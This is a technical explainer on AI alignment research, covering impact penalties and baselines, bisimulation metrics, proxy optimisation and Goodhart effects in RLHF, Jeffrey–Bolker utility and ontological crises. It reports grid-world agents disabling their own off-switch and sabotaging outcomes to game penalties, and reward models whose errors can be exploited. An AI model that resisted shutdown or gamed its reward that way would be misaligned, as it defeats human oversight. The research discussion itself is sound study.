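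In two worlds, agents penalized against a badly chosen baseline scored lower than an agent with no penalty. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. The agent without a penalty scored 0.8. Agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with the starting state as the baseline scored 0, because they took the dish off the belt to stop the person from eating it. In the second, the agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the belt. The agent without a penalty scored 0.98. An agent using discounted relative reachability with the inaction baseline scored 0, because it collected the reward and then put the vase back to be smashed, as would have happened if it had done nothing.

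In a third world, the shortest path pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. Agents without a penalty scored 0, as did agents penalised for losing access to the baseline state. Agents penalised using relative reachability or attainable utility scored close to 1 under every baseline. With the stepwise inaction baseline, both measures did well in all three worlds.

Turner and colleagues tested an agent in five grid worlds, using 30 random goals, a discount factor of 0.996 and λ = 0.67. The agent had to avoid wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

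| Agent | Failures |
|---|---|
| No penalty | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | off-switch, rescued vase |
| Attainable utility, starting state | off-switch, pallet |
| Attainable utility, inaction | rescued vase |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, decreases only | off-switch |
| Attainable utility, stepwise, all changes | none |

Turner and colleagues penalise both gains and losses in what the agent can achieve, because a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it from disabling its off-switch. If the alternative is shutdown, disabling the switch is a gain. But Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also hinder the agent from making desirable changes.

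Comparing single steps is not enough here. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it now has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing now has a value of 249, only 1 less, because an agent pursuing this goal would disable the switch on the next step. The successful agent in the table therefore used a perfect model of its world to compare what would follow if it stayed passive for several steps, while a version without a model disabled the switch.

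The two teams got different results in one case. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiments, every penalty with the starting-state baseline stopped the agent from disabling the switch, whereas in Turner and colleagues' experiments, theirs did so only when λ was above 1. The size of the penalty may explain the difference, since Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the best for each case. They chose it using a performance score that counted the side effects and was hidden from the agent. Their results therefore show that a suitable weight exists, but not that developers could find it without knowing which side effects to look for.

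Armstrong and Levinstein had already warned that gradually lowering the penalty's weight until the AI does something useful could be dangerous, because there may be no safe setting between doing nothing and doing too much. Turner told AXRP that even with a working control for impact, competing firms would be tempted to allow a little more impact each time.

Stepwise inaction also has faults. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving along a winding road, where doing nothing at any point means a crash. Because its actions are compared with a crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Filan raised another example with Turner, in which an agent opens a door and the wind will then break a vase unless the agent closes it. Once the door is open, doing nothing means a broken vase, so closing the door counts as an impact. Turner replied that the baseline is meant to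 allow for people's reactions to the agent but doesn't distinguish people from the wind, and that he didn't yet know how to fix this.

### States with similar futures

Reinforcement learning has another way to derive distances from what can happen next. Two states are *bisimilar* if each action brings the same immediate reward in both, and leads with the same probabilities to states that are themselves bisimilar. This is very strict, since changing a probability from 0.7 to 0.699 can break it. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, present a gradual version that dates from 2004, the *bisimulation metric*:

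d(s, t) = max over actions a of [ c_R |r(s, a) − r(t, a)| + c_T K(P(s, a), P(t, a)) ].

Here r(s, a) is the immediate reward, P(s, a) is the probability distribution over next states, and c_R and c_T are positive weights that add up to at most 1. K is the *Kantorovich distance* between two distributions. Moving probability p over a distance d adds p × d to a total, and K is the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other.

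The definition refers to itself, because K uses the distances we are trying to calculate. We can start by setting every distance to zero and then apply the definition repeatedly. The first round gives the differences in immediate reward, the second adds differences one step later, and after n rounds the error is at most c_T to the power n. Bisimilar states have distance zero even if they are different states, so this distance is a metric only if we treat them as a single state.

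For example, let the discount factor γ and c_T both be 0.9, and let c_R be 0.1. State W gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, and state L gives 0. Their distance satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, so it is 1. Two other states give no reward now and then lead to either W or L. The probability of reaching W is 0.7 from one and 0.6 from the other. To turn one distribution into the other, we move a probability of 0.1 over a distance of 1, so these two states are 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 apart.

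Ferns and colleagues prove that, when c_T is at least γ,

c_R |V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ d(s, t),

where V*(s) is the highest expected total reward from state s. In the example, the two values are 6.3 and 5.4, and 0.1 × 0.9 is exactly 0.09. The proof follows the same rounds as the calculation. Suppose the bound holds for rewards over the next n steps. Moving probability p over distance d then changes c_R times the expected value by at most p × d, so the change can't exceed the Kantorovich distance. Adding the difference in immediate reward gives the bound for n + 1 steps. The converse fails. States with equal values can be far apart, for instance if going left brings the reward in one and going right brings it in the other.

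Ferns and colleagues wanted to merge similar states to make large problems small enough to solve. If all the states in a group are within ε of a central one, the group's value differs from any member's by at most 2ε/(c_R(1 − γ)). With the numbers above, this bound is 200ε, and since no value can exceed 10, it is informative only if ε is below 0.05. They also proved a second bound, which was much tighter in a test on a five-by-five grid.

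The bound on values guarantees that near states are almost equally good only according to the reward function that defines the distance, so a side-effect penalty based on this distance can miss damage that the reward function ignores. Suppose the robot in the nine-square room gets a reward only for being on the east square. Two states that differ only in whether the vase is broken then bring the same reward, and any given move takes both either to another such pair or to a single state. The distance between them is therefore zero, and so is any penalty proportional to it, however large its weight.

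Developers could add a reward for an intact vase, but if they knew to do that, they wouldn't need the penalty. Attainable utility preservation can protect the vase because it uses auxiliary reward functions in addition to the task's. It also misses any side effect that affects none of those auxiliary rewards.

Ignoring details that don't affect reward is useful in machine learning. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) and *PAMD* (2026) describe how researchers use bisimulation distances to train networks that compress complex observations to what matters for the task. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies the idea to language-model agents and notes that two states may be close under this distance even if they look very different.

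### Penalties since 2025

The experiments by Krakovna, Turner and their colleagues date from 2018 and 2019 and used tiny worlds. More recent work has mostly kept a penalty relative to a baseline but changed what the penalty compares. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline and averages only the losses across several value functions. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a multiple of an action's harm rate, relative to a reference action, instead of using distances between states. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), Overman and Bayati replace the auxiliary goals with any functions that score actions, which lets them apply a similar penalty to language-model agents. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), most research on whether such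 agents make unwanted changes has tested finished agents rather than trained them to avoid such changes.

*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options, not other people's. If a robot changes the code on a door and remembers the new one, everyone else is locked out. But the robot can still restore the old code, so it can reach every state it could before, and its relative reachability penalty is zero. When Filan asked Turner why attainable utility preservation doesn't measure people's options directly, Turner answered that it is hard to specify what actions a person could take. He argued that preserving the robot's options gives some protection to people's options if they can still correct the robot and it can still do what they want. In the door example, though, the people locked out may not be able to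 correct the robot.

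## World states as points in Euclidean space: when maximising a proxy does harm

Developers use penalties for side effects to protect things they have left out of an agent's objective. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies what happens to those things without a penalty. The paper represents a world state as a list of n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional Euclidean space. Each number measures a feature that people value, such as happiness or beauty, and has a lower bound. More of any feature is better but uses more resources, and a state is feasible only if its total resource use stays within a fixed limit. True utility depends on every feature. The agent maximises a *proxy*, a utility function that depends on only some of them.

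In one of their examples, a company runs a recommendation system and cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose that no feature can fall below 0 and that the system starts at 3, 3, 6 and 6, for a true utility of 18. If the proxy is revenue plus engagement quality, maximising it raises those two to about 7.1 each and reduces the other two to 0, so true utility falls to about 14.1.

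### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

Suppose an agent has reached the highest feasible proxy utility while some omitted feature is still above its lower bound. Lowering that feature slightly doesn't affect the proxy, and it frees part of the budget. Because cost changes continuously, the agent can use the freed budget to slightly increase a feature that the proxy includes. This raises proxy utility, which contradicts the assumption that it was at its maximum. Every omitted feature must therefore be at its lower bound when proxy utility is at its maximum.

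The proof doesn't use true utility, so, as the philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), it also covers a proxy that people don't value at all and chose only because it was correlated with something they do value. But the proof assumes that every omitted feature uses up some of the budget. If beauty used none of the budget, or reduced how much everything else used, the agent would gain nothing by destroying it.

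### How bad is the result?

Minimising the omitted features may still be an improvement overall. To find out when it is harmful, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a condition that Neth calls *Compactness*. It holds if, for every number v, the states that are within budget (ignoring the lower bounds) and have true utility of at least v form a compact set. A set in Euclidean space is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity.

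They prove that Compactness holds if and only if proxies of this kind can do unlimited harm. That is, for any proxy, any omitted feature and any level v, maximising the proxy eventually brings true utility down to v or below, provided that the feature's lower bound is low enough. The proof that Compactness implies unlimited harm is short. A continuous proxy has a maximum on the compact set of affordable states whose true utility is at least v. From that maximum, the agent can give up a little more of the omitted feature to increase one that the proxy includes, if the lower bound allows it. This trade raises proxy utility, so the highest proxy utility lies outside the set, where true utility is below v.

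The recommendation example doesn't quite fit this theorem, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The theorem requires cost to rise with every feature, but the example's cost uses squares, so it rises as a negative feature falls. The omitted features would therefore stop at 0 however low their bounds were, and true utility would never drop below 14.1.

Neth uses a simpler example. A state has two features, x and y, both at least 0, and is feasible if 2^x + 2^y is at most 20. True utility is x + y, and the proxy is x. True utility is highest when x and y are both log₂ 10, or about 3.32, which gives a total of about 6.64. The proxy is highest when x is log₂ 19 and y is 0, which gives a true utility of about 4.25.

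Maximising the proxy lowers true utility if the agent starts from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but raises it if the agent starts from (2, 2), which is worth 4. In both cases, true utility rises at first if the agent spends the unused budget first. From (2, 2), it can raise x to 4 without reducing y, which brings true utility to 6, before it starts trading y away. People who noticed the subsequent decline could stop the agent, as Neth suggests, but they would need to know whether true utility was rising or falling.

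This example satisfies Compactness, so Compactness alone doesn't imply that maximising the proxy makes things worse than they were. Whether it does depends on the lower bounds. If y could fall to −1, the proxy's maximum would be worth only 3.29, which is also less than the value of (2, 2).

Neth also objects that Compactness excludes every utility function that is bounded below. If utility never falls below 0, every state that satisfies the resource constraint has utility of at least 0, and these states extend to infinity because Compactness ignores the lower bounds on features. Yet proxies can do harm when utility is bounded. The function 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)) rescales true utility, x + y, to lie between 0 and 1 without changing the order of any two states, so an agent that starts from (3, 3) and maximises x ends up worse off, as before. Unbounded utilities also have the problems with infinite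 expectations described earlier.

We can answer this second objection by stating the condition for every state z instead of every number v. The states that the resource constraint allows and that are at least as good as z must then form a compact set. The squeezed utility function meets this condition because it ranks states the same way as x + y. The proof of harm still works, but the result still depends on the lower bounds, since the proof shows that the agent ends up in a state worse than z when those bounds are low enough.

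### Balance instead of compactness

Neth proposes two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* requires at least one omitted feature to be above its minimum in every feasible state with the highest true utility. Maximising the proxy minimises all the omitted features, so it then can't lead to the best feasible state. *Actual Balance* requires some omitted feature to be above its minimum in the starting state, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its minimum to be worse than the starting state. If this condition holds, maximising the proxy leaves people worse off than if the agent had done nothing.

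The conditions differ in how much they assume about the utility function.

| Condition | Changes to the utility function that preserve it | Starting from (3, 3) | Starting from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compactness | A new scale and zero point | Holds | Holds |
| Minimal Balance | Any change that keeps the same best states | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance | Any change that keeps the order of states | Holds | Fails |

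Measuring the loss requires more than an ordering of states. Neth defines the *ideal proxy loss* as the difference in true utility between the best feasible state and the proxy's maximum, which is 2.40 in the example. Working out the true utility function and maximising it is worthwhile if doing so reduces utility by less than this amount. The *actual proxy loss* is the difference in true utility between the starting state and the proxy's maximum, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25 from (2, 2).

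Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion, so the argument is only as strong as the case for that condition. Neth defends it by suggesting that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. But whether the condition holds also depends on the agent's budget. If a more capable agent had a budget of 100 instead of 20, the proxy's maximum would be worth log₂ 99, or about 6.63, and even people starting from (3, 3) would gain. If true utility were the product of x and y, no budget would be large enough, because y = 0 makes the product 0. So in this model, whether a powerful agent with an incomplete objective does harm depends largely on whether enough of one good can make up for the loss of another.

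### What the argument needs from Euclidean space

None of these results uses the distance between two states. Replacing happiness with its cube throughout would change the distances, but it would preserve the order of happiness levels and introduce no jumps. The same states would be feasible, and the same proofs would work. Compactness requires a topology, and the two balance conditions require only a ranking of states and a lowest level for each feature.

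The proof that omitted features fall to their minimum also assumes that features can vary by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose that x and y in Neth's example must be whole numbers. The highest x the constraint allows is then 4, and y can be 0, 1 or 2 at that value. An agent at (4, 2) can't increase x by reducing y, so it has no reason to reduce y. That state is worth 6, and no other whole-number state is worth more.

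One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies, in which people keep updating the proxy, relies on distances between states. They define the *sensitivity* of a feature as the rate at which it adds to true utility divided by the rate at which it adds to cost. At (3, 1), the sensitivity of y is four times that of x, so y belongs in the proxy. Cubing a feature multiplies both rates by the same factor, so sensitivity doesn't depend on how we measure the feature. But the guarantee of steady improvement requires a metric, because it holds only if the agent stays within a small enough distance of its state at the last update. Neth replies that anyone able to measure the sensitivity of every feature would have little need for a proxy.

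Proxies can do harm even when states have no features. In one model in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, the states form a finite set, and training guarantees only that the agent's values differ from people's on at most a share β of them, counting states equally. If people regard no state as perfect, some proxy that meets this guarantee leads to the worst possible result exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. For example, an agent controls two railway switches with four possible settings, one of which makes two trains crash. If β is 1/4, the agent can agree with people about the other three settings and still value the crash most. This doesn't show that training is likely to produce such a proxy. Describing the crash in more detail adds states, so a smaller β is then enough to let a harmful proxy through.

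*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also uses no features, and its rewards are bounded. It assumes that an agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. A safe proxy must then contain at least D/p bits of information about the true reward. The term p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any given outcome, and D grows with the gap between the reward the designers require and the reward from optimising an unrelated objective. If these rewards are 0.5 and 0.01, with little variation in the second, D is about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designers must supply at least 2.3 million bits.

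In another version of the theorem, outcomes fall into known groups of equal-value outcomes, and p is the probability of reaching a group. This can lower the requirement considerably, though Marklund and colleagues doubt that it would in practice. Knowing which outcomes are similar could make a safe objective easier to specify, but only if similar outcomes have similar value.

### Random errors in the proxy

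Neth's model has no probabilities, although he notes that the features could be expected values. Uncertainty is central to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The paper studies *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which developers train a reward model on people's judgements and then train a language model to score well on it. An outcome is a complete text. Its proxy reward is U = V + X, where V is its true utility and X is the reward model's error.

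The base distribution is π₀, the original language model's probabilities for each text. Training looks for a new distribution π that maximises

E_π[U] − β·D(π‖π₀),

where E_π[U] is the average proxy reward under π, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Developers hope that keeping π close to π₀ will limit the damage from errors in the reward model.

Whether it can do so depends on how quickly very high rewards become improbable under π₀. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under π₀, some policy has an average reward as high as we like and a divergence as close to zero as we like.

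To construct such a policy, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of texts with rewards above t to c/t, for some constant c. These texts then add at least c to the average reward, while the divergence is approximately

(c/t) · ln[ (c/t) / P(U > t) ],

where P is the probability under π₀. With c = 10, the divergence in natural logarithms is as follows.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | Divergence if P(U > x) = 1/x³ | Divergence if P(U > x) = e^(−x) |
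|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the heavy-tailed case, the penalty disappears while the average reward stays at least 10 higher. If V itself is light-tailed, the policy's true utility approaches a level no higher than the original model's, because almost all its texts are the same as before. Training won't necessarily find such a policy, and Kwa and colleagues think reward and divergence would more likely both grow.

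They get a similar result for an agent that picks at random among texts with a proxy reward of at least t. If V and X are independent, the average true utility of these texts is

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv / ∫ f(v) P(X ≥ t − v) dv,

where f is the density of V under π₀. Each level v of true utility counts in proportion to how common it is and how often the error makes up the remaining t − v. Suppose t is 100, and compare texts with true utilities of 1 and 0, which need errors of 99 and 100. If the error's tail is 1/x³, the smaller error is only 3 per cent more likely, so selecting for high reward hardly favours better texts. If the tail is e^(−x), the smaller error is 2.7 times as likely. If the error is normally distributed with variance 1, it is about 10⁴³ times as likely, so selection strongly favours true utility.

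Developers could make a heavy-tailed reward light-tailed by capping it or taking its logarithm. Kwa and colleagues warn that this can distort the objective, for example by making a trading agent indifferent to very large losses. Taking logarithms also wouldn't help with the agent that picks texts above a threshold, because the texts would keep the same order and the agent would pick the same ones. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) changes the penalty instead. It proves that replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with a Rényi divergence, which more heavily penalises making rare events more likely, prevents unlimited proxy reward for a class of tails. But limiting the proxy reward doesn't guarantee that true utility rises.

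Kwa and colleagues found little evidence of heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed rewards to 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, but its rewards for random strings were harder to classify. Whether rewards are heavy-tailed therefore depends on both the reward model and the base distribution. A search for high-scoring texts also found none worth exploiting. Using the best text 1 per cent of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, with a divergence of 13.35.

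Light tails are reassuring only if the error is independent of true utility, which Kwa and colleagues doubt. In their counterexample, V has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model makes errors only when V is between −1 and 1. These errors average zero and have variance 4. Very high rewards then nearly always come from errors, so selecting for them can't raise true utility above about 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but it is 1, because a text with V near 1 needs a slightly smaller error.)

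When the error depends on true utility, a lighter tail can make the outcome worse. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses a case in which large errors tend to occur where true utility is low, and true utility can't fall below 0. The error's tail is proportional to 1/x^b, so a larger b means a lighter tail. As the threshold m rises, the average true utility of the selected outcomes falls roughly as 1/m^(b−1). Raising the threshold tenfold therefore divides that average by about 100 if b is 3, and by about 1,000 if b is 4.

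## Utility over events, and utility when the description of the world changes

The models in the last section assign a utility to every complete state of the world. No real agent could do this one state at a time, because a complete description of even one room contains more detail than the agent could store. In the 1960s, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker developed a version of expected utility theory that assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions, such as "it will rain tomorrow" or "I will take the umbrella", and so doesn't need complete states. Jeffrey called the utility of a proposition its *desirability*.

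### The value of "A or B"

One of Savage's examples of an outcome is a refreshing swim with friends. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, points out that the swimmer might get cramp, and that a swimmer with cramp might drown, so the value of the swim depends on how probable these events are. In the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, every proposition is like the swim. Its desirability is the average desirability of the ways in which it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. If A and B can't both be true,

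U(A or B) = [P(A)·U(A) + P(B)·U(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Suppose A has probability 0.2 and desirability 10, and B has probability 0.3 and desirability 0. The desirability of "A or B" is then (0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 0)/0.5 = 4. An agent that learned only that one of the two was true would give A a probability of 0.4, so the news would be worth 0.4 × 10 = 4 to it.

We can also multiply each proposition's desirability by its probability and call the result v, so v(A) is 2 and v(B) is 0. Like probability, v adds up over propositions that exclude one another. So v("A or B") is 2, and dividing by the probability of 0.5 gives 4 again. Desirability is therefore the ratio of two measures on propositions, v and probability, although v can be negative.

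Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent must also rank a lottery that gives A and B equal chances, which would be worth 5. Jeffrey's agent need not, because A and B keep the probabilities it already gives them. Such a lottery may be causally impossible. For example, no coin toss can decide whether tomorrow is fine, so it is odd to require a preference about a coin that does. Jeffrey's agent keeps its actual beliefs about what causes what, and Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this his theory's main advantage.

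Bolker's version of the theory assumes that the propositions are *atomless*: any proposition the agent considers possible divides into two more specific ones that it also considers possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy justifies this assumption with the example of a coin toss. "A" divides into "A, and the coin would land heads" and "A, and the coin would land tails", and further tosses divide these again. If A has probability 0.2, each part has probability 0.1 after one toss, 0.05 after two, and so on. No proposition describes the world completely, so none has a desirability independent of the agent's probabilities.

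### Preferences that don't determine beliefs

Bolker proved that if preferences over propositions are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy two further axioms, they yield a probability and a desirability for each proposition. The first axiom, *Averaging*, requires "A or B" to rank between A and B when A and B are mutually exclusive. Averaging is weaker than Independence and, according to the encyclopedia, doesn't directly conflict with the choices in Allais's example.

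The second axiom, *Impartiality*, lets us compare probabilities. Suppose A and B both have desirability 4, and C has probability 0.1 and desirability 10. If A has probability 0.1, "A or C" has desirability 7. If B has probability 0.4, "B or C" has desirability only 5.2, because C accounts for less of its probability. Two equally desirable propositions A and B therefore have the same probability if "A or C" and "B or C" are equally desirable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same result for every C that is incompatible with both A and B and is more or less desirable than they are. Jeffrey admitted that the axiom "is there because we need it".

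The resulting numbers are less definite than Savage's. Suppose an agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely tomorrow. Every way for the day to stay dry has desirability 1, and every way for it to rain has desirability −1. We can multiply each proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its desirability, and divide its desirability by the same number.

| Proposition | First probability | First desirability | Second probability | Second desirability |
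|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Rain, or dry and a coin lands heads | 0.75 | −0.33 | 0.625 | −0.4 |
| Dry or rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs of columns obey the averaging formula and rank all propositions in the same order, so we can't determine from the agent's preferences which pair is right. The two sets of probabilities differ even in which propositions are more likely. Rain is more probable than "dry, and a coin doesn't land heads twice in a row" under the first set (0.5 against 0.375), but less probable under the second (0.25 against about 0.56).

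This happens because Jeffrey's agent ranks fewer things than Savage's, so its preferences contain less information. The encyclopedia describes two ways to obtain a single probability function. The philosopher James Joyce adds conditions on which propositions the agent considers more likely than others, and Richard Bradley adds conditional propositions of the form "if A, then B" to the ranking. Joyce doesn't think the original theory is at fault, since he sees no reason why reasonable conditions on preferences alone should determine an agent's beliefs.

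The probabilities are also unique if desirability has no upper or lower limit. The theory allows this because it doesn't let anyone construct a St Petersburg game by attaching invented probabilities to ever better prizes. But Averaging requires v to be finite, so an agent violates the axioms if it already gives some probability to playing a St Petersburg game and values the prizes in proportion to their size. The theory therefore allows unbounded utilities only in agents that consider the best and worst events improbable enough.

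Broome concludes that a utility function with no upper limit need not imply extreme desirability, because a function with an upper limit can sometimes represent the same preferences. If every proposition's desirability U is above −1, we can multiply its probability by 1 + U and divide its desirability by 1 + U without changing the preferences. No desirability then exceeds 1. For example, a proposition with desirability 99 now has desirability 0.99 and a probability a hundred times as high.

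### Demski's case against reductive utility

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Abram Demski (2020) uses the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to criticise a view he calls *reductive utility*. On this view, an outcome is a possible physical configuration of the universe, the agent has a utility function on these configurations, and a computer could calculate the utility of any of them as accurately as we like.

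Demski objects to starting from the universe instead of from the agent. Under that approach, if the universe consists of quarks and the agent values beauty, the agent's utility function must include a procedure for detecting beauty in an arrangement of quarks. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition about a table has the same standing as one about a quark, and the agent can value either without knowing what the world is ultimately made of.

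His other objection is that a computable utility function on infinite histories must be continuous. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. For the history in which it never presses the button, a program that calculates utilities to within 1 must print a number between −11 and −9. It must do so after reading only a finite part of the history, such as the first thousand days. If the agent instead first presses the button on day 1,001, the program reads the same thousand days and prints the same number, but the correct answer is 10. So no program can calculate this utility function, which has the same kind of jump as the earlier example of the agent that always waits.

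Some serious preferences have this structure too. One commenter would prefer that nothing ever destroy all life, but no finite stretch of history can show that life will last forever.

Demski replies that an agent only needs to calculate its expectations. Suppose it gives probability 1/2 to never pressing the button, 1/4 to pressing it on day 1, 1/8 to pressing it on day 2, and so on. Its expected utility is 0. After one day without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After three days, these figures are 1/9 and −7.8. The agent can do this arithmetic every day without knowing how its history ends. Since pressing the button is worth 10, the agent presses it immediately.

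### Kosoy's review and other replies

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, reviewed Demski's essay and found the case for the Jeffrey–Bolker theory weak. She accepts that defining utility in terms of the best current physics is a real problem, because the agent's understanding of physics will change. But she argues that Jeffrey and Bolker only hint at a solution, since a complete one would have to specify the language of the propositions and how observations change their desirability. She also argues that the agent can keep a utility function. Her own theory, *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, keeps one by replacing ordinary expectations with ones that allow for uncertainty without definite probabilities, although she acknowledges drawbacks to the theory.

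On computability, Kosoy changes the agent's beliefs about the button. Suppose the agent believes that someone chooses a program at random on the first day, and that the agent will press the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. A computer can calculate the probability of any finite record of presses by running programs for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever presses the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops, which no algorithm can calculate to any desired accuracy. The expected utility is then uncomputable, like the utility function. Demski's example therefore depends on convenient probabilities, and Kosoy asks how often an agent would have them.

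Demski's preferred answer is *logical induction*, a method of assigning probabilities to statements that the agent can't yet prove or disprove. The agent can revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make them too easy to exploit with bets. Demski concedes that if delay brings some benefit, such an agent may put off pressing the button forever while always believing that it will eventually press it. Its beliefs would be coherent at every stage, but its builders might object strongly, so he counts this as an alignment problem.

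Other readers questioned whether a utility function needs to be computable. One observed that people often pursue things they can't evaluate. A company director, for example, can choose the more profitable of two options by comparing their immediate effects, without calculating total profits under either. This point undermines an argument for the view that Demski attacks, so it supports his conclusion without requiring Jeffrey's theory.

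Another commenter proposed keeping the utility function but using only two outcomes, "the agent presses the button at some time" and "it never does", which makes the function a two-entry table that is easy to compute. Demski answered that the agent observes one day at a time, so this outcome space can't represent what it sees. He added a second concern, the quality of each day, which matters less than the button but can't be reduced to two outcomes. The commenter replied that the outcomes in a utility function need not cover everything the agent has beliefs about. This reply is sound, since Savage's theory also separates outcomes from states, but the agent's beliefs must still connect the two, and Kosoy's difficulty arises in that connection.

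Demski later acknowledged that he hadn't made a good case against utility functions in general, and had only shown that a particular view of them has an alternative that may be more useful. A further comment explains that this view is optional because an outcome in probability theory is one of the possible results of an experiment, and we can reason about a coin toss without imagining two whole universes.

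### What is lost without points

When individual outcomes exist, we can define the utility of each one and then integrate to get the average utility of a set of outcomes. The Jeffrey–Bolker theory starts from the averages and does without individual outcomes, which makes little difference in examples where we already know what the outcomes are. Bolker's (1998) standard example of Averaging, in *The Logic of Decision*, ranks sets by the expected value of a function under a probability measure.

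Averages over events can leave the utility of an exact outcome undetermined. Consider the walker in the rain from the first section, whose utility is 10 minus the rainfall in millimetres and who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 10. "Exactly 3.7 millimetres" has probability zero, so the ranking excludes it. But "between 3.6 and 3.8" has desirability 6.3, and so does any narrower interval centred on 3.7, so we can recover the utility of exactly 3.7 millimetres as a limit. With the coat that fails at 2 millimetres, utility drops from 10 to 0 there, and every small interval centred on 2 has desirability 5. The ranking therefore doesn't determine whether exactly 2 millimetres has utility 10 or 0. This matters little, because no choice between events of positive probability depends on it.

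A more important consequence is that the boundary between desires and beliefs is no longer clear. Suppose a swim without cramp has desirability 10 and a swim with cramp has desirability −20. If the probability of cramp is 0.1, the swim is worth 7, and if it is 0.3, the swim is worth 1. Developers who assigned utilities to complete outcomes could leave the agent to learn the probabilities. In an atomless theory, "a swim without cramp" is an average over more specific possibilities, so its desirability changes if the agent learns something about sharks. Broome takes seriously the idea that people's preferences have no fixed outcomes underneath them, but he allows that complete possible worlds might serve as outcomes.

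An atomless theory also has no smallest propositions to count. Every outcome can be divided further, so someone who claims that most outcomes are bad can't defend the claim by listing them. The agent's own probabilities can still serve as a measure, but its preferences may fit more than one set of probabilities, as the example of rain and dry weather showed.

### When the agent's model is replaced

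An agent that learns may reject the model in which its developers defined its utility function. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an *ontological crisis*. In its example, an agent knows classical physics and tries to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms. De Blanc wants a systematic way to translate the old utility function into the new model.

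He considers models with finitely many hidden states. For every action, a model gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state, and it also gives the probability of each observation in each state. The agent's actions and observations are the same in both models. De Blanc looks for a map φ that assigns to each new state s a probability distribution over the old states o. The utility of a new state is then the average

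U_new(s) = Σ φ(o|s) · U_old(o).

To choose φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map that leads from the old states to the new ones. Suppose the agent wants to predict the effect of an action in the new model. It could translate its state into the old model, predict the effect there, and translate the result back. The two maps are good if this detour gives nearly the same prediction as the new model itself, if the corresponding detour through the new model works for the old one, and if translated states lead to the right observations. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total. (His printed formula for the observations multiplies matrices whose sizes don't match, but his verbal description makes the intention clear.)

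De Blanc tests the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four cells. The agent can move left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. His program started from random maps and found several local optima. The best result from ten runs appears below, with a second goal added for comparison.

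| New cell | Matching old cell | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
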